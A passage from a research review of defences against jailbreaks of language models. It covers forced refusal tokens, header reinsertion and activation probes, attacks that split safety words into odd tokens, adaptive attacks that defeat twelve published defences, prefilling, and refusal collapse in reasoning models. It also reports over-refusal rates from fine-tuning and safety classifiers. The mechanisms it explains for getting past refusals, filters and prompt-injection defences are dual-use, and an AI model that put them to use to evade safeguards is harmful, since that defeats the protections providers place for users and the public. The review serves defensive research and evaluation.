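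The expert is also a practical burden, since every new model needs its own. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) used *SafeDecoding* as a baseline, which required training new experts for Qwen and Mistral. With D-STT, a developer only has to count first words.

Both defences control only the opening of an answer and leave the rest to the original model. Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 answers (about one in eight), the model first refused and then complied. The one example they print comes from Guanaco. Gu and colleagues' manual check found no problem, although they used different models. If a model can switch from refusing to helping partway through an answer, a provider needs some way to intervene after the opening.

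### Putting the assistant marker back

Models also link refusal with the assistant header, a set of tokens in the chat template, because refusals come directly after it in safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts this header again partway through an answer. The model is then back at the position where it learned to refuse, but its context now includes the harmful text it has just written. Unlike a forced "I", the header doesn't commit the answer to any particular words.

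In the simpler version, called rethinking, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals and copies the conversation. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the user receives it and the answer stops. If not, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals.

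The second version runs the header through the model once and, without waiting for any output, reads the activations at a header token in a middle layer, usually the role word "assistant". It passes them to a simple classifier, or probe, which separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out data. Activations at an inserted newline gave a weaker signal than those at a header token, so interrupting the text isn't enough to produce the full signal.

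The first tests used long prefills. The researchers started Gemma-2-9B's answers with 500 tokens of harmful text, taken from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. These are the refusal rates that followed, in percent:

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
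| Rethinking | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The second row shows the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, which used harmful openings of at most 100 tokens. It still helped with 500-token openings but failed on roughly half of the requests. The probe stayed near 100 percent even after 2,500 tokens.

There is one doubt about the probe's score. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful text for training the classifier came from a jailbroken GPT model too, apparently the same one that supplied the test prefills, although the main text names public collections instead. If the appendix is right, the classifier may have learned something about that model's style as well as about harm. The jailbreak tests don't have this problem, because there each model wrote its own answers. These are attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over GCG,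 AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, in percent:

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | Separate guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Rethinking works well on models that are already hard to jailbreak and badly on the rest. It let most attacks on Ministral through. It has the same limitation as D-STT because it only gives the model another chance to refuse, and a model with weak safety training often still doesn't. The probe does much better on the same models, which suggests that they detect the harm even when they don't refuse.

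The abstract gives the probe's success rates as below 3 percent, which is true of the average over these models but not of Qwen2.5. On the JailbreakBench requests, the five averages range from 3.5 to 8 percent. The last column shows IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate model that checks the conversation for harm. It matched or beat the probe on four of the five models. The probe's advantage is that it needs less time and memory. For a 10,000-token answer, each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes with the probe, compared with nearly half a second and over 900 megabytes with a guard model.

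The checks added little over-refusal, and the probe added the least. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe raised a false alarm on 0.4 percent of XSTest questions and rethinking on 6.2 percent. These figures exclude the model's own refusals, which were 14.0 percent and which the method doesn't fix. D-STT added 8.8 points on the same questions and model.

The researchers also tried rethinking on Claude Sonnet 4, when Anthropic's interface still accepted prefilled answers. After 100 tokens of harmful prefill, the model refused fewer than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. They couldn't insert the header directly, so they added a second assistant message containing only the word "assistant", which made Anthropic's software insert it. Refusals rose to at least 90 percent at every prefill length they tested, up to 2,500 tokens. They couldn't use the probe because outsiders can't read Claude's activations.

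Fine-tuning weakens the method more than the headline results suggest. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped over 99 percent of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2. But the success rate of AutoDAN attacks rose from 2 percent to 34 percent after 100 steps and to 50 percent after 500. Fine-tuning had changed the activations that the probe reads. Switching off the new weights during the check lowered the rates only to 16 and 38 percent. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would probably have to retrain the probe for each fine-tuned model.

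Even when the checks work, a user reading the answer as it appears can see some harmful text before it stops. In the jailbreak tests, the software checked every 25 tokens, so that much could get through. A provider can avoid this by holding back each stretch of text until it passes the check. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the checks, just as they can leave out D-STT or *SafeDecoding*.

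## Safety words split into pieces, 2025 to 2026

Refusal can also fail earlier, while the model is still processing the request. The Llama-3 tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". If a user replaces the "i" with a digit or adds a space in the middle of the word, the tokenizer can't merge across that character and produces different pieces. A person can still read the word, but the model receives tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data. A trailing space, in contrast, leaves every word of the request intact.

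The same text can be split into tokens in many valid ways without changing its characters. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that models still understand unusual splits, but refuse harmful requests less reliably when they are split this way. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also reports that chat models handle token sequences absent from their training surprisingly well. If a model can read a split word, something other than misreading must explain its failure to refuse.

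### Reversing the first token

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, looked for that explanation in five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how far refusal leads compliance in the scores for the first token of the answer:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{a \in A} z_a$$

*R* is a short list of tokens that open refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", and *A* is a list of tokens that open compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". For one request to Qwen-3-4B, splitting words moved the gap from 23 to −5. The best refusal token went from being about ten billion times as likely as the best compliant one to about 150 times less likely.

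The researchers took 50 HarmBench requests for each model and used a search to split words until the gap turned negative. A judge model then rated the answers of four of the models:

| Model | Gap reversed | Fully harmful answers | Partly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 of 50 | 12 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 of 49 | 10 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 of 41 | 5 of 41 | 11 of 41 |
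| Qwen-3-4B | 42 of 49 | 3 of 41 | 9 of 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41 of 49 | not rated | not rated |

The search reversed the gap on 80 to 100 percent of the requests that initially had a positive gap. Because the search was designed only to reverse the gap, this result shows how easily the gap reverses, but not that splitting words causes the reversal.

According to the abstract, 48 percent of the reversals led to "genuinely harmful" outputs. That figure combines the 18 percent that were fully harmful with the 30 percent that were partly harmful, a label the judge was told to use only for answers with significant caveats. In the remaining 52 percent, the model opened its answer differently but did no harm. The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each answer, which is often too little to tell whether useful instructions or a late refusal followed.

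A positive gap doesn't always mean a refusal, either. Mistral complied with 48 of 100 unaltered requests, although its gap was positive on all 50 requests in the main test. Some of its harmful answers after a reversal may be ones it would have given anyway. Across four models pooled together, a refused request had a higher gap than an answered one 84 percent of the time. The figure was 98 percent for Llama but only 66 percent for Qwen-2.5, so the first-token results are a much better guide to refusals in Llama than in Qwen-2.5.

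### Is splitting the cause?

Li and colleagues tested the cause more directly by trying about 520,000 single-letter changes on four models. Every change altered the tokens, but only 13 to 25 percent moved the gap by more than one point. The sensitive positions were mostly in the words that made the request harmful.

They also altered one word per request, either one of these safety words or a neutral word, with up to 200 attempts. By phrase matching, altering a safety word broke Llama's refusals on 40.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.3 percent for a neutral word. All six models tested showed the same pattern, including a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, but only four did when a judge model checked for actual harm. Altering a neutral word broke Gemma's refusals on 6.3 percent of requests with a single attempt and on 65.5 percent with enough attempts.

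As a further control, the researchers added unusual characters that created extra tokens but left the safety words whole. These characters moved the gap by 0.48 points on average, less than half the 1.07 points for spaces that split words. The comparison covered only Qwen-3-4B, but it and the one-word test together are good evidence that splitting the safety words matters.

There is less evidence that the models understood the split words in requests they failed to refuse. Li and colleagues showed each model 20 split safety words and asked what they referred to. The models identified between 30 and 60 percent of them, and the weakest, Gemma, missed 14 of the 20. When a model doesn't recognise a word, it may fail to refuse because it doesn't know what the user wants. The paper doesn't check whether models also failed to refuse when they recognised the word.

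### Where the signal is lost

Li and colleagues then used activation patching, which Leong and colleagues had applied to the template tokens. They copied activations from the intact request into the run with split words, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this restored the gap.

The refusal signal forms in roughly the last 30 percent of the layers, according to a calculation of how much each layer adds to the gap. The abstract says patching located the disruption there, but the layers that restored the most in patching were usually nearer the middle, such as layer 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B and layer 9 of 32 in Mistral. Each estimate comes from only 20 requests and is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way.

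Another problem is that the results in the paper's appendix don't seem to fit the method described there. The researchers say they replaced the activations at the position where the answer begins. Doing this at the last layers should restore nearly the whole gap, because the model computes its scores from those activations. But for a fine-tuned Llama, the reported recovery is about 100 percent in the early layers and 1 percent in the last ones. That pattern would make more sense if the researchers had replaced the activations at the words of the request. The late layers probably produce much of the refusal signal, but these results don't establish that the damage happens there.

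Splitting the words reduced attention to them in the Qwen and Gemma models and increased it in Llama and Mistral. The gap collapsed in all five, so attention doesn't explain the failure in a simple way. Suffixes found by search seem to work differently, by drawing attention away from the harmful request.

### What the safety data leave out

The average gap was 1.6 to 2.6 points for the base versions of three of the models and 9.0 to 15.7 points for the chat versions. Chat training therefore creates most of the signal that split words disrupt, so the contents of the safety data matter.

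Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety collections and found no intentionally split words. If the scanner caught everything, such examples would make up at most about one in 10,000. But in a test on artificial examples, it caught only 30 percent of requests with three added spaces and 53 percent of those with six, though it caught all of those with ten. Li and colleagues argue that these misses don't matter because reliable attacks use at least ten spaces, but their own example reversed the gap with only eight.

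The companies that built the five models have not published their safety data, so the public collections are only a substitute. A more basic limitation is that the preferred answer in one of these collections was often just the less harmful of two, not a refusal. When the researchers fine-tuned models on those preferred answers in a pilot, the models refused only 8 to 17 percent of harmful requests.

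### Training on split words

If missing examples cause the weakness, adding them should repair it. Li and colleagues altered words in half of the harmful training requests and paired them with refusals. They then trained a small set of added weights by either supervised fine-tuning or preference training. For the test, they tried up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 HarmBench requests and counted partly harmful answers as successes. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that each model refused, in percent:

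| Model | ASR before | ASR, preference training | ASR, fine-tuning | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused, preference training | Harmless refused, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
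| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 66.8 |

Preference training caused no extra refusals of harmless questions, but it didn't reliably stop attacks. It worked best on Mistral. When the researchers repeated the Mistral training on a smaller set with four random seeds, attacks succeeded 20, 22, 25 and 37 percent of the time. The average was 26 percent, down from 35 percent, but a developer who trained only once might see no improvement. Larger training sets brought no clear improvement for Llama or Qwen-2.5. For the other two models, the researchers had too few training pairs to tell whether the method or the amount of data was the problem.

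According to the paper, supervised fine-tuning fixed the weakness in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The attack success rates support this for Llama and Gemma, though both ended up refusing two thirds of the harmless questions. Mistral's attack success rate fell by only 4.5 points, even though the search now reversed the first-token gap on 22 percent of harmful requests instead of 94 percent. This shows that the gap predicts Mistral's behaviour poorly.

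The researchers also ran the search on harmless requests that a model was about to refuse by mistake. In Mistral, the share of these refusals that the search could reverse fell from 95.5 to 4 percent after the training. The training had therefore strengthened refusal whether or not the request was harmful, whereas a targeted repair would have left the mistaken refusals easy to reverse.

Li and colleagues conclude that split words in the training data are "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair. Their results support "not sufficient" for the training method they tried, because adding split words didn't by itself teach a model to refuse the right requests. The experiments don't show that split words are necessary. A Llama model trained on refusals with ordinary spelling changed almost as much as one trained on altered words. The search reversed this model's gap on harmful requests 49 points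 less often than before, compared with 55 points less often after training on altered words. The model refused 67.6 percent of the harmless questions. One of the two most selective repairs, on Qwen-2.5, also used only ordinary spelling.

The recipe may explain some of the over-refusal, because the paper describes altered harmful requests paired with refusals but no altered harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Jain and colleagues greatly reduced over-refusal by adding harmless look-alikes, which seems worth trying here too.

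Training on varied splits works well for at least one other skill. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions about the letters in words, splitting the text differently each time. Its accuracy stayed almost constant as the test questions became more fragmented, and it lost no accuracy on normally split text. The same model trained only on standard splits lost 29.8 percent of its accuracy. Without new training, ten worked examples with varied splits raised a larger Llama's accuracy on fragmented questions from 72.3 to 80.7 percent. Steger and colleagues report no tests of refusal.

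### Repairs outside the model

In Li and colleagues' tests, a separate filter worked better than either kind of training. When Llama Guard 3 checked the requests first, the attack success rate fell to 10 percent for Llama and 7 percent for Mistral, and refusals of harmless questions rose by only 0.8 points. The filter is a model with 8 billion parameters, so running it takes substantial extra computation. Its success suggests that the harm can still be recognised from the altered text.

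Undoing the spelling changes takes fewer resources. Turning digits and stray capitals back into ordinary letters restored refusal in 60 to 100 percent of cases, but similar clean-up mostly failed on words broken by spaces.

Developers have also used splitting as a defence. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed splitting prompts at random to break up the token combinations that suffixes found by search depend on. When Gu and colleagues later tested this on Llama-2, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 32 percent to zero. But the phrase-matched success rate rose from 10 to 48 percent under DeepInception and from 0 to 36 percent under ReNeLLM. GPT-4 rated those answers close to harmless on average, at 1.12 and 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of them apparently lacked the usual refusal wording but gave no real help, like the harmless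 half of the answers after a reversed gap.

### How much the judge matters

To check their scoring, Li and colleagues had three judge models rate the same 200 answers, 50 from each of four versions of Llama. For the version with preference training, the attack success rate was 24, 32 or 42 percent, depending on the judge. The paper's uncertainty of 18 points comes from this gap, the largest they found. The sample was small and came from one model family, and no person checked the ratings.

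Llama's drop from 37 to 6 percent after fine-tuning is too large for judge error to explain. Judge error could explain Mistral's seven-point gain from preference training, although using the same judge before and after should cancel some of it. The judges agreed only that the untrained and preference-trained versions scored well above the other two, but the paper says they ranked all four in the same order. When the researchers took the majority verdict for each answer, the preference-trained version scored 36 percent, worse than the untrained version's 32.

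### Differences between models and languages

Models vary widely in how well they resist altered characters. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested seven open models on four groups of changes, including broken words, look-alike letters and encoded text. The average attack success rate ranged from 18.5 percent for gpt-oss-20b to 85.5 percent for Mistral-7B. Model size didn't predict the success rate. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, it was 78 percent for the model with 7 billion parameters, 40 percent for 8 billion, 78.5 percent for 14 billion and 64 percent for 32 billion.

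Sarabamoun used only ten underlying requests, relied largely on keyword scoring and didn't report how often the models refused the same requests in plain spelling. That missing baseline could matter considerably, because Li and colleagues' version of Mistral refused only 104 of 200 HarmBench requests in plain spelling. A high success rate on Mistral therefore partly reflects weak refusal even without the attack. The differences among the DeepSeek models are harder to explain, and Sarabamoun's study doesn't separate the effects of tokenization from those of safety training.

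The results also apply mainly to English, the only language that Li and colleagues tested. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compared 27 languages on six ordinary tasks. Models were more sensitive to unusual splits in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. Fine-tuning on English alone improved robustness in other languages, though training on many splits worked best. Whether refusal follows the same pattern is unknown.

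### No test of a forced first token

Nobody seems to have tested whether forcing the first token restores refusal when split words have broken it. Li and colleagues left out *SafeDecoding* because they were studying the cause rather than comparing defences. Gu and colleagues ran eight attacks against D-STT, but none of them tests split words on their own.

The result would help show what splitting damages, because a forced "I" works only if the model still recognises the request as one to refuse. The word-recognition results suggest that models recognise some split words but not others, and that the proportion varies between models. A forced token would therefore probably repair only some of the failures.

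## Attackers who know the defence and models that reason first, 2025 to 2026

Designers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Gu and colleagues, for instance, tested D-STT on only 20 adaptive prompts, using suffixes found by searching on a single model. Most tests of token defences have also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that answer immediately. Many current systems are larger and reason at length before they answer, and attackers can adapt to their defences.

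### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections still provide once attackers adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

Their standard comes from computer security. They assumed that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has a lot of computing power, and they did not call a defence robust if any kind of adaptive attack defeated it. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed. These are the success rates of their automated attacks, in percent:

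| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95 |
| Text added to the prompt | RPO | 98 |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100 |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100 |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90 |
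| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71 |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95 |
| Check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | above 80 |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence. The first two defences had let through as little as 1 percent of a fixed collection of older attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent.

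None of the 12 defences forces a refusal token. Most of the tests concern prompt injection, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. RPO is the most similar to the token defences, because it adds text found by gradient search to prevent harmful answers, much as Single Token Alignment adds a trained embedding. An embedding can take values that no text can, so it might resist attacks better than RPO did, but Nasr and colleagues didn't test one.

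A defence that withstands a gradient search for an adversarial suffix may still fail against a better attack. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a Llama model retrained against injections kept the success rate of a gradient search below 5 percent. An evolutionary search succeeded 96 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a defence of the same general type. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and computationally demanding. GCG, one such attack, typically uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a 20-token suffix.

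Keeping a defence's design secret gave limited protection. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request and compares the model's behaviour in the two runs. Attackers who knew nothing about this design succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for those who knew the paper and the code. The MELON test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the Model Armor test used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these failures aren't limited to small models.

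On a selected group of tasks, the human participants together broke every defence, while the evolutionary search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of them against one program, but real services also face hundreds of people.

The rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely followed each original paper's tests. The rates also measure what a determined attacker can achieve, which is likely more than an ordinary user could. The researchers still recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attacks.

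### What a fair test of a token defence requires

A fair test would correct the weaknesses in the test of D-STT. It would have to run the attacker's search on each model with the defence in place, and aim for a harmful answer, not just a polite opening.

The number of attempts matters as well. If an attack fails on all *n* requests, the highest true success rate compatible with this at 95 percent confidence is

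$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the attack fails on all 100 requests, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for the 20 requests used to test D-STT. Claiming a rate below 1 percent requires 299 failures in a row. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks no stronger than the one tested.

Researchers should test harmless requests in the same run, with the same settings. Otherwise they could take the safety figure for a refusal token from a strict threshold and the over-refusal figure from a lenient one, and report a combination that the model doesn't achieve at any single threshold. The harmless set should include requests that merely sound dangerous, such as the Python question.

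The judge has to read the whole answer, since a model can refuse first and then comply, or agree and then deliver nothing harmful.

If the attacker's program uses an automatic judge's verdicts as a score to maximise, it may find outputs that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

They also recommend that designers try to break their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily query. This would take few resources for D-STT, which needs no training.

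Among the token defences, Zhang and colleagues' reset token and Chen and colleagues' trained embeddings have had the best adaptive tests. But both tests relied on suffix searches, and neither team measured refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. Even if a better test failed to break either defence, that would not prove it secure.

### When the first token opens the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, then a fixed marker that closes it, then its answer. The first token after the assistant marker therefore begins the chain of thought. If the provider forces that token to be "I", the model may continue with "I need to work out what the user wants", which doesn't commit it to either refusing or complying.

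With *c* as the chain of thought, the chance of refusing a request *x* after a forced "I" is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x, \text{I}) = \sum_c P(c \mid x, \text{I})\; P(\text{refusal} \mid x, \text{I}, c)$$

A made-up example shows why the position of a forced token matters more in a reasoning model. Suppose that 40 percent of the reasoning chains for some jailbreak end in a decision to refuse, and that the model refuses 98 percent of the time after those chains and 10 percent of the time after the rest. The overall refusal rate is then 45 percent. If forcing "I" at the start of the reasoning raises the share of chains that end in a decision to refuse from 40 to 45 percent, the overall rate rises to only 50 percent. If the provider instead forces "I" at the start of the answer, and this raises the refusal rate after the other chains from 10 to 50 percent, the overall rate rises to 69 percent.

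Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied the point where the reasoning ends. They trained a simple classifier on 256 examples to tell refusals from ordinary answers by the activations at the last token, and it was right over 95 percent of the time. They then used it to compute the probability of refusal, which they called the refusal score, at every token while reasoning models worked on harmful requests.

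In models with weak safety training, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which belong to the closing marker. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop, and in such models the score sometimes rose at the end. The decisive change happens at fixed text just before the answer, as with the template tokens that Leong and colleagues studied in ordinary chat models.

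The high classifier score during reasoning is not enough to show that the model intends to refuse, although the researchers interpret it that way. The classifier's examples of refusals all came from harmful requests, and its examples of ordinary answers came from a general chat collection, so it may partly detect harmful topics. If so, a model reasoning about burglary would get a high score whether or not it was going to refuse.

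The experiments that changed the models' behaviour are better evidence. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early, the score dropped less and the models refused more often. They found a small set of attention heads that pushed the score down at the closing marker. Switching off 3 percent of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10 percent. This isn't a practical fix, because the same heads may serve other purposes, and switching off too many can make the output collapse.

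For a repair they turned to fine-tuning. From about 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 with the largest gap between the highest refusal score during reasoning and the score at the end. The table shows the results for two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates and the last two are accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, all in percent:

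| Safety examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| 700 selected | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 44.7 |

Yin and colleagues call the safety of the last two rows comparable, but two to six times as many attacks succeeded with the smaller set. The smaller set did reduce accuracy less. The main results don't compare the selected examples with 700 chosen at random, so we can't tell how much the selection helped. They also don't include a test on harmless requests that sound harmful, and the WildJailbreak attacks come from the same collection as the training data.

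A token defence could force an "I" after the marker that closes the chain of thought, where refusal fails in the weaker models. This might not work, because the chain of thought may already contain a plan for a helpful answer, which the model could follow as easily after "I" as after "Sure". Yin and colleagues did not test this. A model whose refusal does not drop sharply at that point may not need the token.

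A stray space after the assistant marker would probably do less damage to a reasoning model than it did to Vicuna. It would disturb the first words of the reasoning, but the usual marker that ends the reasoning would still come before the answer. This is a guess based on the order of the tokens, and a poor start to the reasoning could still affect the answer.

Reasoning does not reliably make a model harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models resisted one kind of jailbreak better with reasoning switched off, which fits the result of cutting the reasoning short. But this was only one scenario, and OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better than Claude on the jailbreak tests overall.

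Some current models can still answer without reasoning first. DeepSeek lets customers turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, reasoning is always on in those two models, but each model decides when to reason and for how long. The first token they generate for a simple request may therefore still be part of the answer.

### Who can still write the opening of an answer

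Lin and colleagues' 2024 tests on Claude and GPT-3.5 relied on prefilling, and access to it now differs widely between companies. In October 2025 Anthropic still recommended prefilling to customers, though only with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.6 came out without support for it on 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

By contrast, as of November 2026, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a beta option that forces the answer to begin with text the customer supplies. In thinking mode, the customer can also supply the reasoning. Huawei Cloud, which hosts open-weight models, described a similar option in August 2026, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as its example.

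| Service and model | Can the customer supply the opening? |
|---|---|
| Claude before the 4.6 generation | Yes, with extended reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | No, the request returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026 | The request can return an error |
| DeepSeek Flash and V4 Pro | Yes, in beta |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on Huawei Cloud | Yes |

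Preventing customers from writing the start of a model's answer blocks a defence as well as an attack. A company that builds on Claude Fable 5.1 can't force the model to start its answers with "I", although Anthropic could do so in its own software. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases*, an undated guide, lists protection against jailbreaks as one reason for customers to write the start of an answer. The guide's sample code uses an old Mixtral model, so it is weak evidence about Mistral's current models.

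Anthropic has also blocked some related methods of attack. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that change the sampling settings, which Qi and colleagues had varied to get harmful answers from Llama-2. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, returns an error if a customer changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's later reasoning. Anthropic presents this check as a measure against distillation (training other models on Claude's output), not as a defence against jailbreaks.

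DeepSeek's interface can also return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, in both the reasoning and the answer. This would be a problem for Xhonneux and colleagues' red-flag token, whose probability has to stay hidden from attackers. Researchers could use the probabilities to measure whether a trailing space makes "I" less likely on a current commercial model, if the service keeps the space as typed.

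### Published results for current models

Anthropic still tests prefilling internally. In 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefilled text and harmful system prompts. The safety of newer models evidently still depends on how an answer begins, even if customers can no longer exploit this directly.

The text around a request still affects how safely a model responds. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's chat product, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A test result from one setting therefore may not hold for the same model in another.

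Refusal in these services no longer depends only on the tokens the model writes. Claude Fable 5.1 runs with separate safety classifiers, which can decline a request and report the category of harm. Anthropic's billing rules distinguish refusals before any output from refusals partway through an answer, so the service can evidently stop an answer it has already begun. If a stray character broke the model's own refusal, a classifier might still block the request or the answer. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the classifiers, although most of the filters they broke were small models and none were Anthropic's.

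Such classifiers also over-refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for refusals before any output in three categories, saying it measured few false positives there. Such refusals remain free in the other categories, which suggests that mistakes are more common in at least some of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that on one benchmark the share of tasks that triggered a classifier fell from 42 to 5 percent, with little change in measures of adversarial robustness. This second-hand report suggests that Anthropic could remove many interventions without an obvious loss of safety.

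The companies' figures are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for attackers who get up to 200 attempts and learn from them, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses a different measure of jailbreak resistance. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the success rate. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about an 87 percent chance of working at least once in 200 independent tries, and an attacker who learns from earlier tries should do better.

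A limited search found no test of a single added character on any model from late 2026. The search may have missed one, since system cards are long (the one for Opus 4.5 runs to 153 pages), and companies don't publish everything they test. Without a published test, the public can't tell how vulnerable current commercial models are to a stray space.
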